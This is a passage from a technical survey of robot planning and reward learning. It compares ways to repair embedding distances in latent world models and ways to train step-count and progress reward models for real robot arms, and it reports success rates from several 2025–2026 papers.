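To test the effect of the distance, they kept the trained world models fixed and replaced the squared embedding distance with a critic, a network that estimates the number of steps to the goal. The critic takes the embeddings of the current scene z and the goal g and has the form

V(z, g) = ‖u(z) − u(g)‖ + maxⱼ max(0, vⱼ(g) − vⱼ(z))

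where u and v are learned functions. The first term is the same in both directions, while the second lets a trip and its return differ in length. The critic learns from recorded trajectories, using actual step counts for goals that follow shortly afterwards and bootstrapping for the rest.

Its training loss penalizes estimates that are too high about 32 times as heavily as those that are too low. For trips that take either 4 or 20 steps with equal probability, a squared error weighted this way gives an estimate of about 4.5, where ordinary regression gives 12. (The actual loss grows more slowly for large errors, which should bring the estimate even closer to 4.)

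They tried both costs with LeWorldModel and with PLDM, another world model that learns its own encoder. The three standard planners were the cross-entropy method, MPPI (which averages the sampled action sequences, weighting lower-cost ones more heavily) and gradient descent on the actions. Goals lay 25 or 100 steps ahead in a recording, but every plan covered only 25 steps. Each entry below gives success with embedding distance, then with the critic.

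| World model and goal | Cross-entropy method | MPPI | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, 25 steps | 84.0%, 100% | 70.7%, 95.3% | 94.7%, 96.3% |
| LeWorldModel, 100 steps | 13.3%, 73.0% | 20.0%, 68.0% | 24.0%, 68.0% |
| PLDM, 25 steps | 93.3%, 100% | 64.0%, 95.7% | 90.7%, 94.0% |
| PLDM, 100 steps | 52.0%, 49.3% | 33.3%, 53.3% | 42.0%, 53.0% |

For goals 25 steps away, the critic brought all three planners to between 94% and 100% success. With LeWorldModel, it helped much more on distant goals, raising success by 44 to 60 percentage points with the same model and planner. A 25-step plan usually can't reach such a goal, so the cost has to indicate which intermediate positions are on the right route. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's refitted cost also solved most of the cases that the wall had blocked.

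With PLDM, the critic helped less with distant goals, and not at all with the cross-entropy method, where success fell from 52.0% to 49.3%, a drop well within the margin of error for 150 test episodes. With the same critic, a better planner still did well on the 100-step goals. RP1, a network that Sommer and Schilling trained to improve action sequences step by step, reached 94.0% with PLDM and 99.3% with LeWorldModel. Its lead over the standard planners with the critic comes from the planner, not the distance. However, RP1 had the advantage of being trained separately for each goal distance, and its developers used simulated test runs to choose the best version, while the standard planners kept settings from earlier work.

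### A pose and a cube

The same paper repeated the comparison with a simulated two-joint arm that had to match a pictured pose. Embedding distance often did better on this task. Using LeWorldModel and a tolerance of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the cross-entropy method succeeded in 98.7% of cases with embedding distance and 88.0% with the critic. With PLDM, the figures were 96.7% and 75.3%. For the other two planners, switching between embedding distance and the critic changed the success rate by less than six percentage points in either direction.

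This agrees with LEXA's results for poses, although one system trained a policy and the other searched for plans. But the dot in the two rooms is also under direct control, and embedding distance failed badly there when the goal was far away. Direct control is therefore not enough for embedding distance to work well. Its success depends on whether scenes that look more like the goal are also fewer steps from it, and a wall can prevent this as easily as an object can.

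The critic may have had the information needed for precise control, despite its poor results with the arm. With LeWorldModel and half the tolerance, RP1 reached 95.3% using the critic, while the cross-entropy method reached 63.3% with the critic and 80.3% with embedding distance. Perhaps the cross-entropy method, which tries 9,000 sequences per decision, found poses that the critic wrongly rated as close.

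In a third environment, a robot arm had to move a cube to a position shown in an image. Doing nothing succeeded in 56.0% of cases with goals 25 steps ahead and in 45.3% with goals 100 steps ahead, presumably because the cube was often close enough to its goal at the start. Sommer and Schilling therefore also report how much of the gap between doing nothing and 100% success each planner closed. With the cross-entropy method and LeWorldModel, replacing embedding distance with the critic raised this score from 40.9% to 54.5% for the nearer goals and from 23.2% to 59.2% for the farther ones. The critic improved all three standard planners with both world models.

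Some of the remaining failures with the cube came from the world model. When the gripper missed the cube, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would move with it, and RP1 chose actions that relied on this prediction. To fix this, Sommer and Schilling collected new recordings, including failures, and retrained the world models and RP1 on them. For goals 25 steps away, RP1's adjusted score then rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWorldModel and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM.

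## Can latent distance be repaired for planning?

LeWorldModel's embeddings contain the dot's position in the two-room task almost perfectly, but the distance between them is a poor guide to far-off goals. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) mapped this distance by placing the dot throughout both rooms and comparing each image with a goal image. For one goal, the rank correlation between embedding distance and the length of the shortest route, where 1 means both give the same order, was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. Some regions far from the goal had lower embedding distances than their surroundings, and in every failed run the dot got stuck far from its goal.

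### Why a straight line misleads

The dot's two coordinates determine everything in a two-room image, but the image's embedding has 192 dimensions. The embeddings of all possible images therefore form a two-dimensional sheet, which can bend and fold inside the 192-dimensional space. Euclidean distance is measured along the straight line between two embeddings. Most points on that line lie off the sheet, so they don't correspond to any position of the dot, and no action leads to them.

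Suppose the embeddings of a corridor lie along a circle of radius 5, and each step moves the embedding one unit along the circle. The straight-line distance to a goal k steps away is then 10 sin(k/10). It is 4.8 at 5 steps, 10.0 at 15 steps and only 3.3 at 28 steps. If the corridor ends at 28 steps, every short plan that leaves the end raises the distance, so the planner stays there.

You et al. found support for this picture by drawing two-dimensional maps of the embeddings. Three methods that rely on each embedding's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between map distances and true distances. A method that tries to preserve all Euclidean distances folded the space onto itself and reached only 0.32. Therefore, only short distances between embeddings were informative.

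### Why the average distance levels off

Bends in the sheet can explain the false minima. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, give a reason why embedding distance may also stop growing with time. Let X be the embedding of a scene and Y the embedding of a goal that the recording reaches k steps later. Over many such pairs, the average squared distance is

D(k) = E‖X − Y‖² = B(k) − 2q(k)

B(k) is the squared difference between the mean of X and the mean of Y, plus the variances of both. The term q(k) is the covariance between X and Y, summed over the coordinates, which reflects how closely the two vary together. For scenes Δ steps farther from the same goals, the average changes by

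D(k + Δ) − D(k) = [B(k + Δ) − B(k)] − 2[q(k + Δ) − q(k)]

The size of this change can't exceed |B(k + Δ) − B(k)| + 2|q(k + Δ) − q(k)|. If B and q barely change, scenes at the two separations have nearly the same average distance from the goal.

LeWorldModel's training encourages this because it pushes every coordinate toward a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps B near 2 per coordinate. If the covariance per coordinate between states k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ, going from one step to two adds 0.18 to the average squared distance per coordinate, but going from 20 steps to 21 adds only 0.024, and the distance never exceeds 2.

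The bound concerns averages, so individual scenes could still be in the right order. Yu and Ye checked this on 50 recorded runs in each of two simulated mazes. They compared pairs of scenes about 100 steps from the goal, one five steps nearer than the other. The nearer scene had the smaller Euclidean distance to the goal 53% of the time in one maze and 50% in the other, hardly better than guessing.

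### Training trajectories to run straight

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, change the encoder so that Euclidean distance becomes more useful. For three consecutive embeddings, they compute the two movements vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ and vₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₂ − zₜ₊₁, and train the encoder and predictor together with the loss

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ(1 − cos(vₜ, vₜ₊₁))

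where ẑ is the predicted embedding. The second term is 0 if the trajectory continues straight on, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses. If ten movements of one unit all point the same way, the first and last embeddings are ten units apart, so distance matches the number of steps. The loss controls only the angle, though, and doesn't require movements of equal length.

Straightening should also help planners that improve a sequence of actions by gradient descent. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified world model in which the next embedding is Az + Ba, where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. Gradient descent is slow when the cost is much steeper in some directions than in others. If A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature over K steps is at most

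κ(B)² · [(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)]^(2(K − 1))

where κ(B) measures how unevenly actions affect the embedding. For K = 5, the second factor is about 5 if ε is 0.1 and about 140 if ε is 0.3. Their actual predictors are not linear, so the proof explains the idea without guaranteeing the result.

The cleanest test compared the same encoder with and without the straightening term. The encoder was a small trainable network on top of frozen DINOv2 features, and the goals were at most 25 steps away. When the robot executed a single plan without replanning, adding the term raised the success rate from 44% to 94% in a U-shaped maze, from 80% to 91% in a two-room task, from 72% to 83% in a larger maze, and from 70% to 77% at Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into a pictured pose. With replanning, the success rate reached 100% in both the U-shaped maze and the two-room task.

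Straightening lowered success in some of Wang and colleagues' tests, although they describe the improvement as consistent. With the cross-entropy method, the same encoder's success in the larger maze fell from 93% to 87%. For Push-T goals 50 steps away, success with replanning fell from 27% to 24%. The main practical gain may be speed, because straightening brought gradient descent's success closer to that of the cross-entropy method, which took about ten times as long.

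### Matching distances to the task state

A fixed distance can't reweight an embedding's coordinates, so each coordinate's expected contribution to the squared distance is twice its variance. If the coordinate for a block's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the one for the arm has a standard deviation of 1, the arm contributes 100 times as much on average.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, address this with a method called SCALE. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, the family of world models, including LeWorldModel, that predict embeddings instead of pixels.) They add a term to LeWorldModel's training loss:

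L = 1 − corr(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²)

where s holds the task's true state variables, such as an object's position and orientation, scaled to comparable sizes. Half of the pairs come from the same short stretch of a recording and half from different episodes. The simulator supplies the state variables during training, but the planner needs only images.

As a control, Hu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel to predict the same state variables from its embeddings, without adjusting the distances. The table gives success averaged over five search budgets, with a variant of the cross-entropy method as the search algorithm.

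| Task | LeWorldModel | SCALE | State prediction | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
| Two-joint arm | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Move a cube | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Two rooms | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| Maze | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 90.4% |

SCALE beat the control on four of the five tasks, which supports the view that state information has to affect the distance as well as be present in the embedding. But most of the gains are small. A good correlation with state distances also isn't enough. On Push-T, DINO-WM's distances had a rank correlation of 0.70 with state distances, compared with 0.13 for LeWorldModel, yet DINO-WM did worst. Its prediction errors, relative to the spread of its embeddings, were eight times as large as LeWorldModel's.

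The target has its own limit. It is a straight-line difference between state variables, so a wall between two positions doesn't increase it.

### Measuring along a graph of neighbours

You et al. leave LeWorldModel unchanged and measure distance along the sheet. They encode a random sample of training images and build a graph that connects two embeddings if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of a connection is the Euclidean distance between its ends. A standard algorithm then computes the length Dᵢⱼ of the shortest path between every two embeddings vᵢ and vⱼ.

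During planning, the program attaches the predicted embedding q and the goal embedding g to their four nearest neighbours in the graph. The Neighborhood Graph Cost is

C(q, g) = min over i, j of ‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖

If q and g are close enough to be neighbours, the cost is the Euclidean distance between them. In the corridor example, the path through the graph would follow the circle, so the cost at 28 steps would be close to 28 instead of 3.3.

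This cost function raised success from 27% to 95% in the two-room task with goals 75 steps ahead. With goals 100 steps ahead, it raised success from 81% to 100% for the two-joint arm, from 35% to 51% for moving a cube, and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. Planning took at most 7% longer. Giving the Euclidean planner four times as many candidate plans raised its success by at most 3.2 percentage points.

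Most of the graph's benefit came from its shortest paths, rather than from penalizing predictions that look unlike any training image. When You and colleagues kept the attachments to the graph but replaced the shortest paths with Euclidean distances, success on the hardest two-room goals fell to 41%. They also removed prediction errors by running every candidate plan in the simulator. On a subset of the same two-room goals, the Euclidean cost then succeeded in 19% of cases and the graph cost in 100%.

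The start and goal images came from episodes used to train the world model, although the graph excluded those episodes. These results therefore don't show how well the method handles a new scene. The graph also assumes that scenes with neighbouring embeddings are easy to move between, so look-alike images can create false shortcuts, as they can when a method joins recordings.

### Learning which scene comes sooner

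Time-to-Goal, Yu and Ye's method, also keeps LeWorldModel frozen, but trains a small network on its embeddings. For three scenes a, b and c in the order in which a recording shows them, the loss is

L = max(0, 1 + d(a, b) − d(a, c))

where d is Euclidean distance in the small network's output, multiplied by a learned scale. If d(a, b) is 3 and d(a, c) is 3.5, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero once d(a, c) is at least 4. Unlike step-count regression, this teaches the network only which scene is nearer in time, not how many steps away it is.

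Training fixes the earliest scene and compares its distances to two later ones, whereas a planner fixes the goal and compares its distances to earlier scenes. Because d is symmetric, the planner can use the distances learned in training, but this makes sense only if going back takes about as long as going forward.

Yu and Ye tested two versions of the cost, one that uses only the last one or two predicted scenes and one that averages over all of them. The table also includes a planner that sets intermediate goals and uses world models at three time scales.

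| Task | Euclidean | Time-to-Goal, last scenes | Time-to-Goal, all scenes | Three time scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18.0% | 58.7% | 48.3% | 73.3% |
| Four rooms with distractors | 40.7% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 96.0% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% | 42.0% | 17.3% |
| Move a cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 4.0% | 60.0% |

The added network has 0.18 million parameters, compared with 21.6 million for the two extra levels of the three-scale planner. In the first three tasks, only the cost changed. For the cube, Yu and Ye also shortened the initial planning horizon from four predicted steps to two, so the distance may not account for all of that gain. The drop to 4% when the cost covered all scenes probably occurred because the arm must first approach and grip the cube, and this version penalizes it for being far from the goal in the meantime.

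### Spreading a good distance outward

Mylonas and Spyropoulos's refitted cost, which solved most of the two-room cases blocked by the wall, comes from a ranking loss too. Mylonas and Spyropoulos fix the goal g and compare two scenes on the way to it:

L = max(0, m + c(later, g) − c(earlier, g))

where m is a fixed margin. The cost c is the mean squared difference between embeddings after a small network has adjusted them. At first the network makes no adjustment, so c equals the ordinary embedding distance.

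Embedding distance already works near the goal, so training starts there. The planner records its attempts from starting positions in a small square around each goal. The program cuts out loops, fits the network to the order of the remaining scenes, and repeats this three times. It then widens the square and uses the improved cost to collect attempts from farther away. In the two rooms, the square's half-width grew from 6 units to 48 in eight stages.

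The program also uses failed attempts, ranking their scenes by embedding distance to successful routes to the same goal. This ranking is only as accurate as the current cost, so it can reinforce that cost's errors.

In a U-shaped maze, the method raised success from 41 to 48 out of 50. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and doorway to places that were not in the network's training data. In these new layouts, the original cost was lower at the position nearer the goal in 71.9% of pairs, and the adjusted cost was lower there in 85.8%. They did not run the planner in the new layouts.

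The two-room network needed 6,121 attempts for a task whose state is just two coordinates. Describing an arm and a block takes many more coordinates, and the number of starting positions needed to cover the possible states grows rapidly with the number of coordinates.

### When time order isn't enough

*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) jointly trains a world model and a cost that estimates the number of steps between two scenes. The cost has the same form as Sommer and Schilling's critic, so it can differ between a trip and its return. For two scenes from the same recording, training pulls the cost toward the number of steps between them. For scenes from different recordings, it penalizes a cost below a fixed margin, which can be wrong if both recordings pass through similar places. Another loss trains the world model to predict five steps ahead, which matches the planner's horizon.

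In the two-room task, planning with this cost succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 97.4% for LeWorldModel. For the two-joint arm, the gain was only one percentage point, which is within the variation between test runs. For moving a cube, success rose from 68.0% to 82.2%, but Bai and Xiong planned with Euclidean distance in that task. They used the step count only during training, where it improved the embedding.

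On Push-T, the learned cost had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the number of steps between scenes, compared with 0.79 for Euclidean distance in the same model. But planning succeeded in 69% of cases with the learned cost and 86% with Euclidean distance. Almost all the failures with the learned cost came after the robot had touched the block, when it had to adjust the block's position and angle precisely. Using the learned cost far from the block and Euclidean distance near it succeeded in 78% of cases, still below Euclidean distance alone.

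Contact also limited how well the graph cost worked. Even when the simulator executed every candidate plan, planning with this cost succeeded in only 74% of cases with the cube and 36% at Push-T for goals 100 steps ahead. You et al. suggest that states with neighbouring embeddings may differ in physically important ways. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube can look almost the same as one holding it, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it.

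### The straightest embeddings did not plan best

In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a case where straighter trajectories coincided with worse planning. They trained one world model to recover the robot's actions from pairs of embeddings, and another to recover both the actions and the measured physical state. They compared both models with LeWorldModel on a cube task, measuring straightness as the average cosine between consecutive movements.

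| Model | Straightness | Success with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 74% |
| Trained to recover actions | 0.62 | 85% |
| Trained to recover actions and state | 0.55 | 87% |

The average cosine between consecutive steps can be high even when embedding distance poorly reflects elapsed time. If an embedding moves ten steps along a line and then ten steps back, 18 of the 19 cosines are 1 and one is −1, so the average is 0.89, yet the first and last embeddings are identical despite being 20 steps apart. LeWorldModel's trajectories showed signs of this pattern, with long straight stretches and a few near-reversals. On average, 17 directions accounted for 95% of its movement, compared with about 30 and 33 for the other two models.

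Liu and colleagues took LeWorldModel's success rate from its original paper, and the models differ in more than straightness. The comparison also didn't include a version of LeWorldModel trained with Wang and colleagues' straightening term. The result is evidence against using average straightness to choose between models, but it doesn't show that straightening a given model makes it plan worse.

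### What each repair needs

The repairs can't be ranked by the success rates in these papers. In the two-room task, for example, the unrepaired LeWorldModel succeeded in 97.4% of Bai and Xiong's tests but only 91.4% of You and colleagues' easiest ones. The repairs' practical requirements are easier to compare.

| Repair | World model | What it needs besides ordinary recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Straightening | Trained with an extra loss | A suitable weight for that loss |
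| SCALE | Trained with an extra loss | True state variables during training |
| Temporal-Distance-JEPA | Trained with extra losses | A choice of planning cost for each task |
| Time-to-Goal | Unchanged | A small trained network |
| Neighborhood Graph Cost | Unchanged | A stored graph that covers the relevant scenes |
| Expanding curriculum | Unchanged | New attempts from chosen starts, and a signal of success |

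On a physical robot, SCALE would need sensors or labels for the objects' positions, and the curriculum would need someone to reset the scene thousands of times. Time-to-Goal and the graph cost would be easier to try because they could work from existing recordings. However, all the planning results from these seven works come from simulations. Assran and colleagues' tests on real arms used plain embedding distance over short stages, so they don't show whether any of these repairs would let a real robot plan further ahead.

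## How are step-count rewards used on real robots now?

Hartikainen and colleagues' robot hand learned to turn a valve using a network trained only on its own recent images. Newer systems for real robots usually start from large networks pretrained on text and images from the web, and people tend to set the task in words instead of with a goal image. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) used one such network for both the policy and the step count.

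### Steps to go from a pretrained model

They started from PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on robot recordings. From an image and an instruction, it learned to predict the action recorded at that moment, which makes it an imitation policy. It also learned to predict how many steps remained, with the loss

L = −ln p(t′ − t | oₜ, g)

where oₜ is the observation at step t and g is a goal that the recording reaches at step t′. The prediction is a distribution over step counts. For robots that pushed blocks around a table, 50 bins covered the range from 0 to 100 steps. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the distribution was narrow when the robot was about to succeed. When the robot let go of the peg too soon, it split into several peaks, some for a quick recovery and some for a slow one.

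The reward uses only the mean of this distribution, d(o, g):

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

An attempt counts as a success once d(o, g) falls to a small threshold. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this test much more reliable than training the model separately to recognize success. Because d is a mean, as in step-count regression, it gives the number of steps the demonstrators typically needed, not the fewest possible.

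During practice, a frozen copy of the model supplies the rewards and the success test while another copy acts as the policy. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm adjusts the probability of every action in proportion to the discounted rewards that followed it, then discards the batch. It doesn't learn a value function, so it needs no bootstrapping. Unlike Hartikainen and colleagues' method, it never refits its distance estimate as the policy improves.

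The reward is the plain reduction in distance, but the learner discounts it with γ = 0.9, so the discounted sum penalizes the total distance along the route, as the negative distance does. Ghasemipour and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the robot in situations from which the demonstrators finished quickly. Taking the reward and the success test from the same network is riskier. If the network mistakenly gives a distance of zero to a scene 40 steps from the goal, the step into that scene receives a reward of about 40, while an ordinary step forward receives 1. The episode then ends, so no later step can cancel the reward.

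### What practice added to imitation

The main test used real robots that pushed one coloured block to another on instruction. The imitation policy succeeded in about 62% to 63% of attempts, whether it had learned from 20% or 80% of the available recordings. Practice raised this to about 87% or 88% in both cases, and the extra episodes equalled only about 3% of the recordings of this kind of task. Each experiment took about 20 hours. One person supervised three or four robots, returning fallen blocks and occasionally shuffling the rest, but gave the robots no feedback on whether they had succeeded.

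In a simulated version, 10% more robot time, spent on practice, raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as much imitation data raised it only to 60%.

Ghasemipour and colleagues then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which appeared in none of the robot recordings. It is harder to push than a block because it tends to spin. The policy had already practised with blocks, but neither it nor the reward had been trained on pushing the banana. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

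To test how much pretraining improved the reward, the researchers kept the same starting policy in simulation and changed only the network behind the reward. A network that started from random weights gave erratic results and hardly helped when there were few recordings. A network whose vision and language parts had been trained separately did better, and the full PaLI model did best. The PaLI reward led to better policies with 20% of the recordings than the reward from the separately trained network did with 80%.

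These experiments compare practice only with further imitation, so they don't show that a step count beats other rewards, such as a reward for success alone. Success could also fall again if practice went on too long. In the peg task, no camera showed whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the simulator had to supply a bonus when the peg got there. A real robot would have needed another sensor to detect this.

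### Words in place of a goal image

An instruction is easier to supply than a goal image because nobody has to arrange the finished scene first. A goal image also specifies the arm's pose and the lighting, which an instruction leaves unspecified. The same sentence can describe the goal in a new room or from a new camera angle.

Instructions are less precise than goal images. Zhang and colleagues point out that language can leave out physical details, especially in long tasks with several parts. An instruction to move the banana to the left of the table doesn't specify exactly where it should stop or which way it should point, while a photograph shows both. Relabelling is also harder with instructions, because any later frame of a failed attempt can serve as a goal image, but an instruction has to describe what the robot achieved. As a compromise, *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026)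 takes an instruction and, optionally, a goal image.

### Why elapsed time is a poor label

Like *ProgAgent*, many recent models predict a fraction of the task instead of a number of steps. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses this kind of value function in π\*0.6, a 2025 system that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, adopt its target for frame t of a recording with T frames:

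v = −(T − t)/T

The value is the negative of the fraction of steps remaining, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. Adding 1 gives t/T, the fraction of time elapsed, which other models use as a progress score.

Suppose four people each lift a block over the wall. The table shows the labels for the moment the block first reaches the top.

| Recording | Steps left | Share of time elapsed |
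|---|---|---|
| Steady, 100 frames | 50 | 0.50 |
| Waits 100 frames, then the same | 50 | 0.75 |
| Works at half speed | 100 | 0.50 |
| Pauses for 100 frames at the top | 150 | 0.25 |

Both labels change even though the scene is the same each time. Dividing by the length corrects for a slow worker, and counting the remaining steps corrects for a wait at the start, but neither corrects for the pause at the top.

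Mistakes are worse because the label rises steadily through them, as if the task were progressing. If a person drops the block at frame 60 and needs 40 frames to pick it up again, a 100-frame recording becomes 140 frames long. The elapsed share of the recording rises from 0.43 at the drop to 0.71 when the block is back in the gripper.

A trained network can avoid this error because a dropped block looks much like one that nobody has picked up yet, and in most recordings many steps remain after that scene. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' peg task, the predicted step count rose when the robot dropped the peg, but their recordings left plenty of time for recoveries. The count may fail to rise if a setback is rare in the data or hard to see. A network that receives several frames at once may also learn to base its prediction on elapsed time instead of the state of the task.

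Models such as TimeRewarder and VLAC work with pairs of frames. VLAC predicts how much progress was made between two frames, which is negative if the second is further from the goal, and its labels again come from the time between the frames. Such a prediction can serve directly as the reward for one step. But Zhang and colleagues note that the predictions usually have to be added up to give total progress, and their errors add up too. A consistent error of 0.005 per step grows to 0.5 over 100 steps.

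### Comparing whole attempts

Failed attempts pose a further problem, because the last frame of a failure isn't 100% progress and nobody knows what it should be instead. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid the question by asking only which of two videos shows the task done better. Their model, Robometer, starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and minimizes the sum of three losses:

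L = L_progress + L_comparison + L_success

The progress loss uses elapsed time in expert recordings, divided into ten bins, as its label. The success loss trains the model to distinguish the final frame of a completed task from the earlier ones. For the comparison loss, the model receives an instruction and two videos and predicts which video is better. Some pairs contain an expert recording and a failed attempt at the same task. Others include a video of a different task or an expert video played partly backwards. The model receives eight frames of each video, so it can't use their length to compare them.

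The training data consisted of more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The comparisons improved the progress scores even though they train a separate output, presumably because both outputs share one network. Liang and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in recordings from new scenes. The rank correlation was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons and 0.64 when the comparisons also included real failures.

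Robometer provided the rewards for practice on a real robot arm. A pretrained policy, π0, supplied the basic skills, and reinforcement learning steered its choice of actions. Robometer also signalled when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. In 45 minutes or less, success on a simple task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward, a model that scores progress from 1 to 5. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each result comes from 20 trials. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

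### Labels for stages, retries and setbacks

A comparison of two attempts shows which went better, but not when the worse one went wrong. Three research groups have added information about what happens within a recording.

SARM, a reward model from 2025, bases progress on labelled stages of the task instead of elapsed time alone. If the block's arrival above the wall marks the halfway point, that moment can have a progress of 0.5 in all four recordings in the table. But people have to label the stages for every new task.

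SARM2 replaces these task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, such as pushing and pouring. One network recognizes the current action, and its output selects which parts of a second network estimate the value. The second network is still trained to predict the negative of the fraction of steps remaining, so SARM2 uses the actions to help recognize the current point in the task, not to correct the labels. On ten tasks, the mean squared error on held-out demonstrations was 0.020 with the action recognizer and 0.034 without it. This error measures how closely the predictions match the step-count labels, which count any pauses as progress.

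Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use a cheaper kind of label. A person marks the single moment in a recording when someone starts to correct a mistake. Their method, ReTVL, assumes that the value should be lower around that moment than shortly before and shortly after it. For a frame that should have the higher value V₊ and one that should have the lower value V₋, the loss is

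L = −w ln σ((V₊ − V₋)/τ)

Here σ turns the scaled difference into a probability, τ sets how sharp the comparison is, and the weight w shrinks as the higher-valued frame gets farther from the marked moment. Frames far from any retry keep elapsed time as their label, which fixes the overall scale.

Qin and colleagues trained ReTVL on 30 labelled recordings for each of four tasks. On new recordings, it gave the scene before a mistake a higher value than the scene around the retry in 74% of cases. Robometer did so in 8.6%, although its scores followed the order of frames in clean recordings almost perfectly. Qin and colleagues' own version of π\*0.6's value function did so in 29.6%. Training on progress labels lowered by hand around each retry reached 48.6%, so the network learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from the adjusted labels.

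*Event2Reward* covers setbacks that the robot never recovers from, as well as stalls and successful recoveries. Suppose a cup slips from the gripper and the robot later picks it up again. Nobody can say exactly how much progress the drop cost, but the cup on the table must score lower than the cup in the gripper before or after. If the scores before the drop and after the recovery are pₐ and pᵣ, the loss for a frame in between is

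L = max(0, p − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m)²

where m is a margin. With pₐ = 0.6, pᵣ = 0.65 and m = 0.1, a score of 0.7 for the dropped cup gives a loss of 0.04, and any score up to 0.5 gives none. The labels came from about 100,000 raw robot recordings. A language model proposed events and people labelled them independently. On one set of 8,146 recordings, the two agreed about the main type of event in 87.6% of cases.

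Nie and colleagues tested these event relations against comparisons of whole attempts, using the same extra recordings for both. The success rate on four simulated tasks, averaged over practice, was 19.6% with elapsed-time labels alone, 19.4% with whole-attempt comparisons added and 36.7% with event relations added. Event relations alone were not enough, because the scores then varied by only about 0.002 within a recording and gave the robot almost no reward.

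The result for whole-attempt comparisons conflicts with Liang and colleagues' finding that policies learned faster when the reward model had trained on comparisons. The two groups used different training procedures and each tested only a few simulated tasks, so it is uncertain whether such comparisons help in practice. On recordings of unrecovered setbacks, the model trained on both kinds of label satisfied only 54% of the event relations, up from 42% with elapsed time alone.

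### Practising with the reward

Online reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of these models, because the policy changes in response to the reward and can reach scenes unlike the training data. Nie and colleagues use the predicted progress as a potential. Unlike *ProgAgent*, they keep a separate task reward and set the potential to zero in terminal states. Average success after 30 minutes of training on real arms is shown below, where "success only" means the task reward without shaping.

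| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Both learned models first adapted to each task using the same five successful and five flawed recordings, and marking the events took about a minute per task. Each policy was trained three times and tested 20 times after each run. But Event2Reward also used a newer base model than Robometer and different pretraining data, so event relations may account for only part of its lead.

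### Filtering and reweighting recorded data

A reward model can also help without the robot practicing, by picking out the useful parts of existing recordings, as VIP's distance did. Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL only this way. They split recordings into short chunks of actions and measured how much the value rose over each chunk. In imitation, a chunk with an average rise got a weight of 0.5, and a chunk whose rise was at least two standard deviations below average got a weight of zero.

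On four real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, imitation with equal weights succeeded in 41% of trials. Weights from the ReTVL paper's version of π\*0.6's value function raised this to 63%, and ReTVL's own weights raised it to 80%. Both used the same weighting rule, so the difference comes from the values. On test recordings, actions that people marked as bad got an average weight of 0.11 with ReTVL and 0.54 with the other value function.

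Liang and colleagues used Robometer to search unlabelled recordings for the 100 segments that best matched an instruction, then fine-tuned a policy on those segments. The success rate on two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer, averaged 4.5 times that of the best alternative. They also used Robometer's rewards for reinforcement learning on fixed recordings of mixed quality, and the success rate on two tasks averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative. The robot collected no new data in either experiment.

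Chen and colleagues tested both uses of SARM2 on the same two real tasks, folding shorts and wiping a whiteboard. In their practice method, the robot collects a batch of attempts, SARM2 scores them, and a small network learns corrections to the pretrained policy's actions. The first three rows below use only recorded demonstrations. The last three start from the policy in the third row and add three rounds of practice.

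| Training | Shorts laid flat | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| Imitation weighted by SARM2 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning with SARM2 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Practice, success only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
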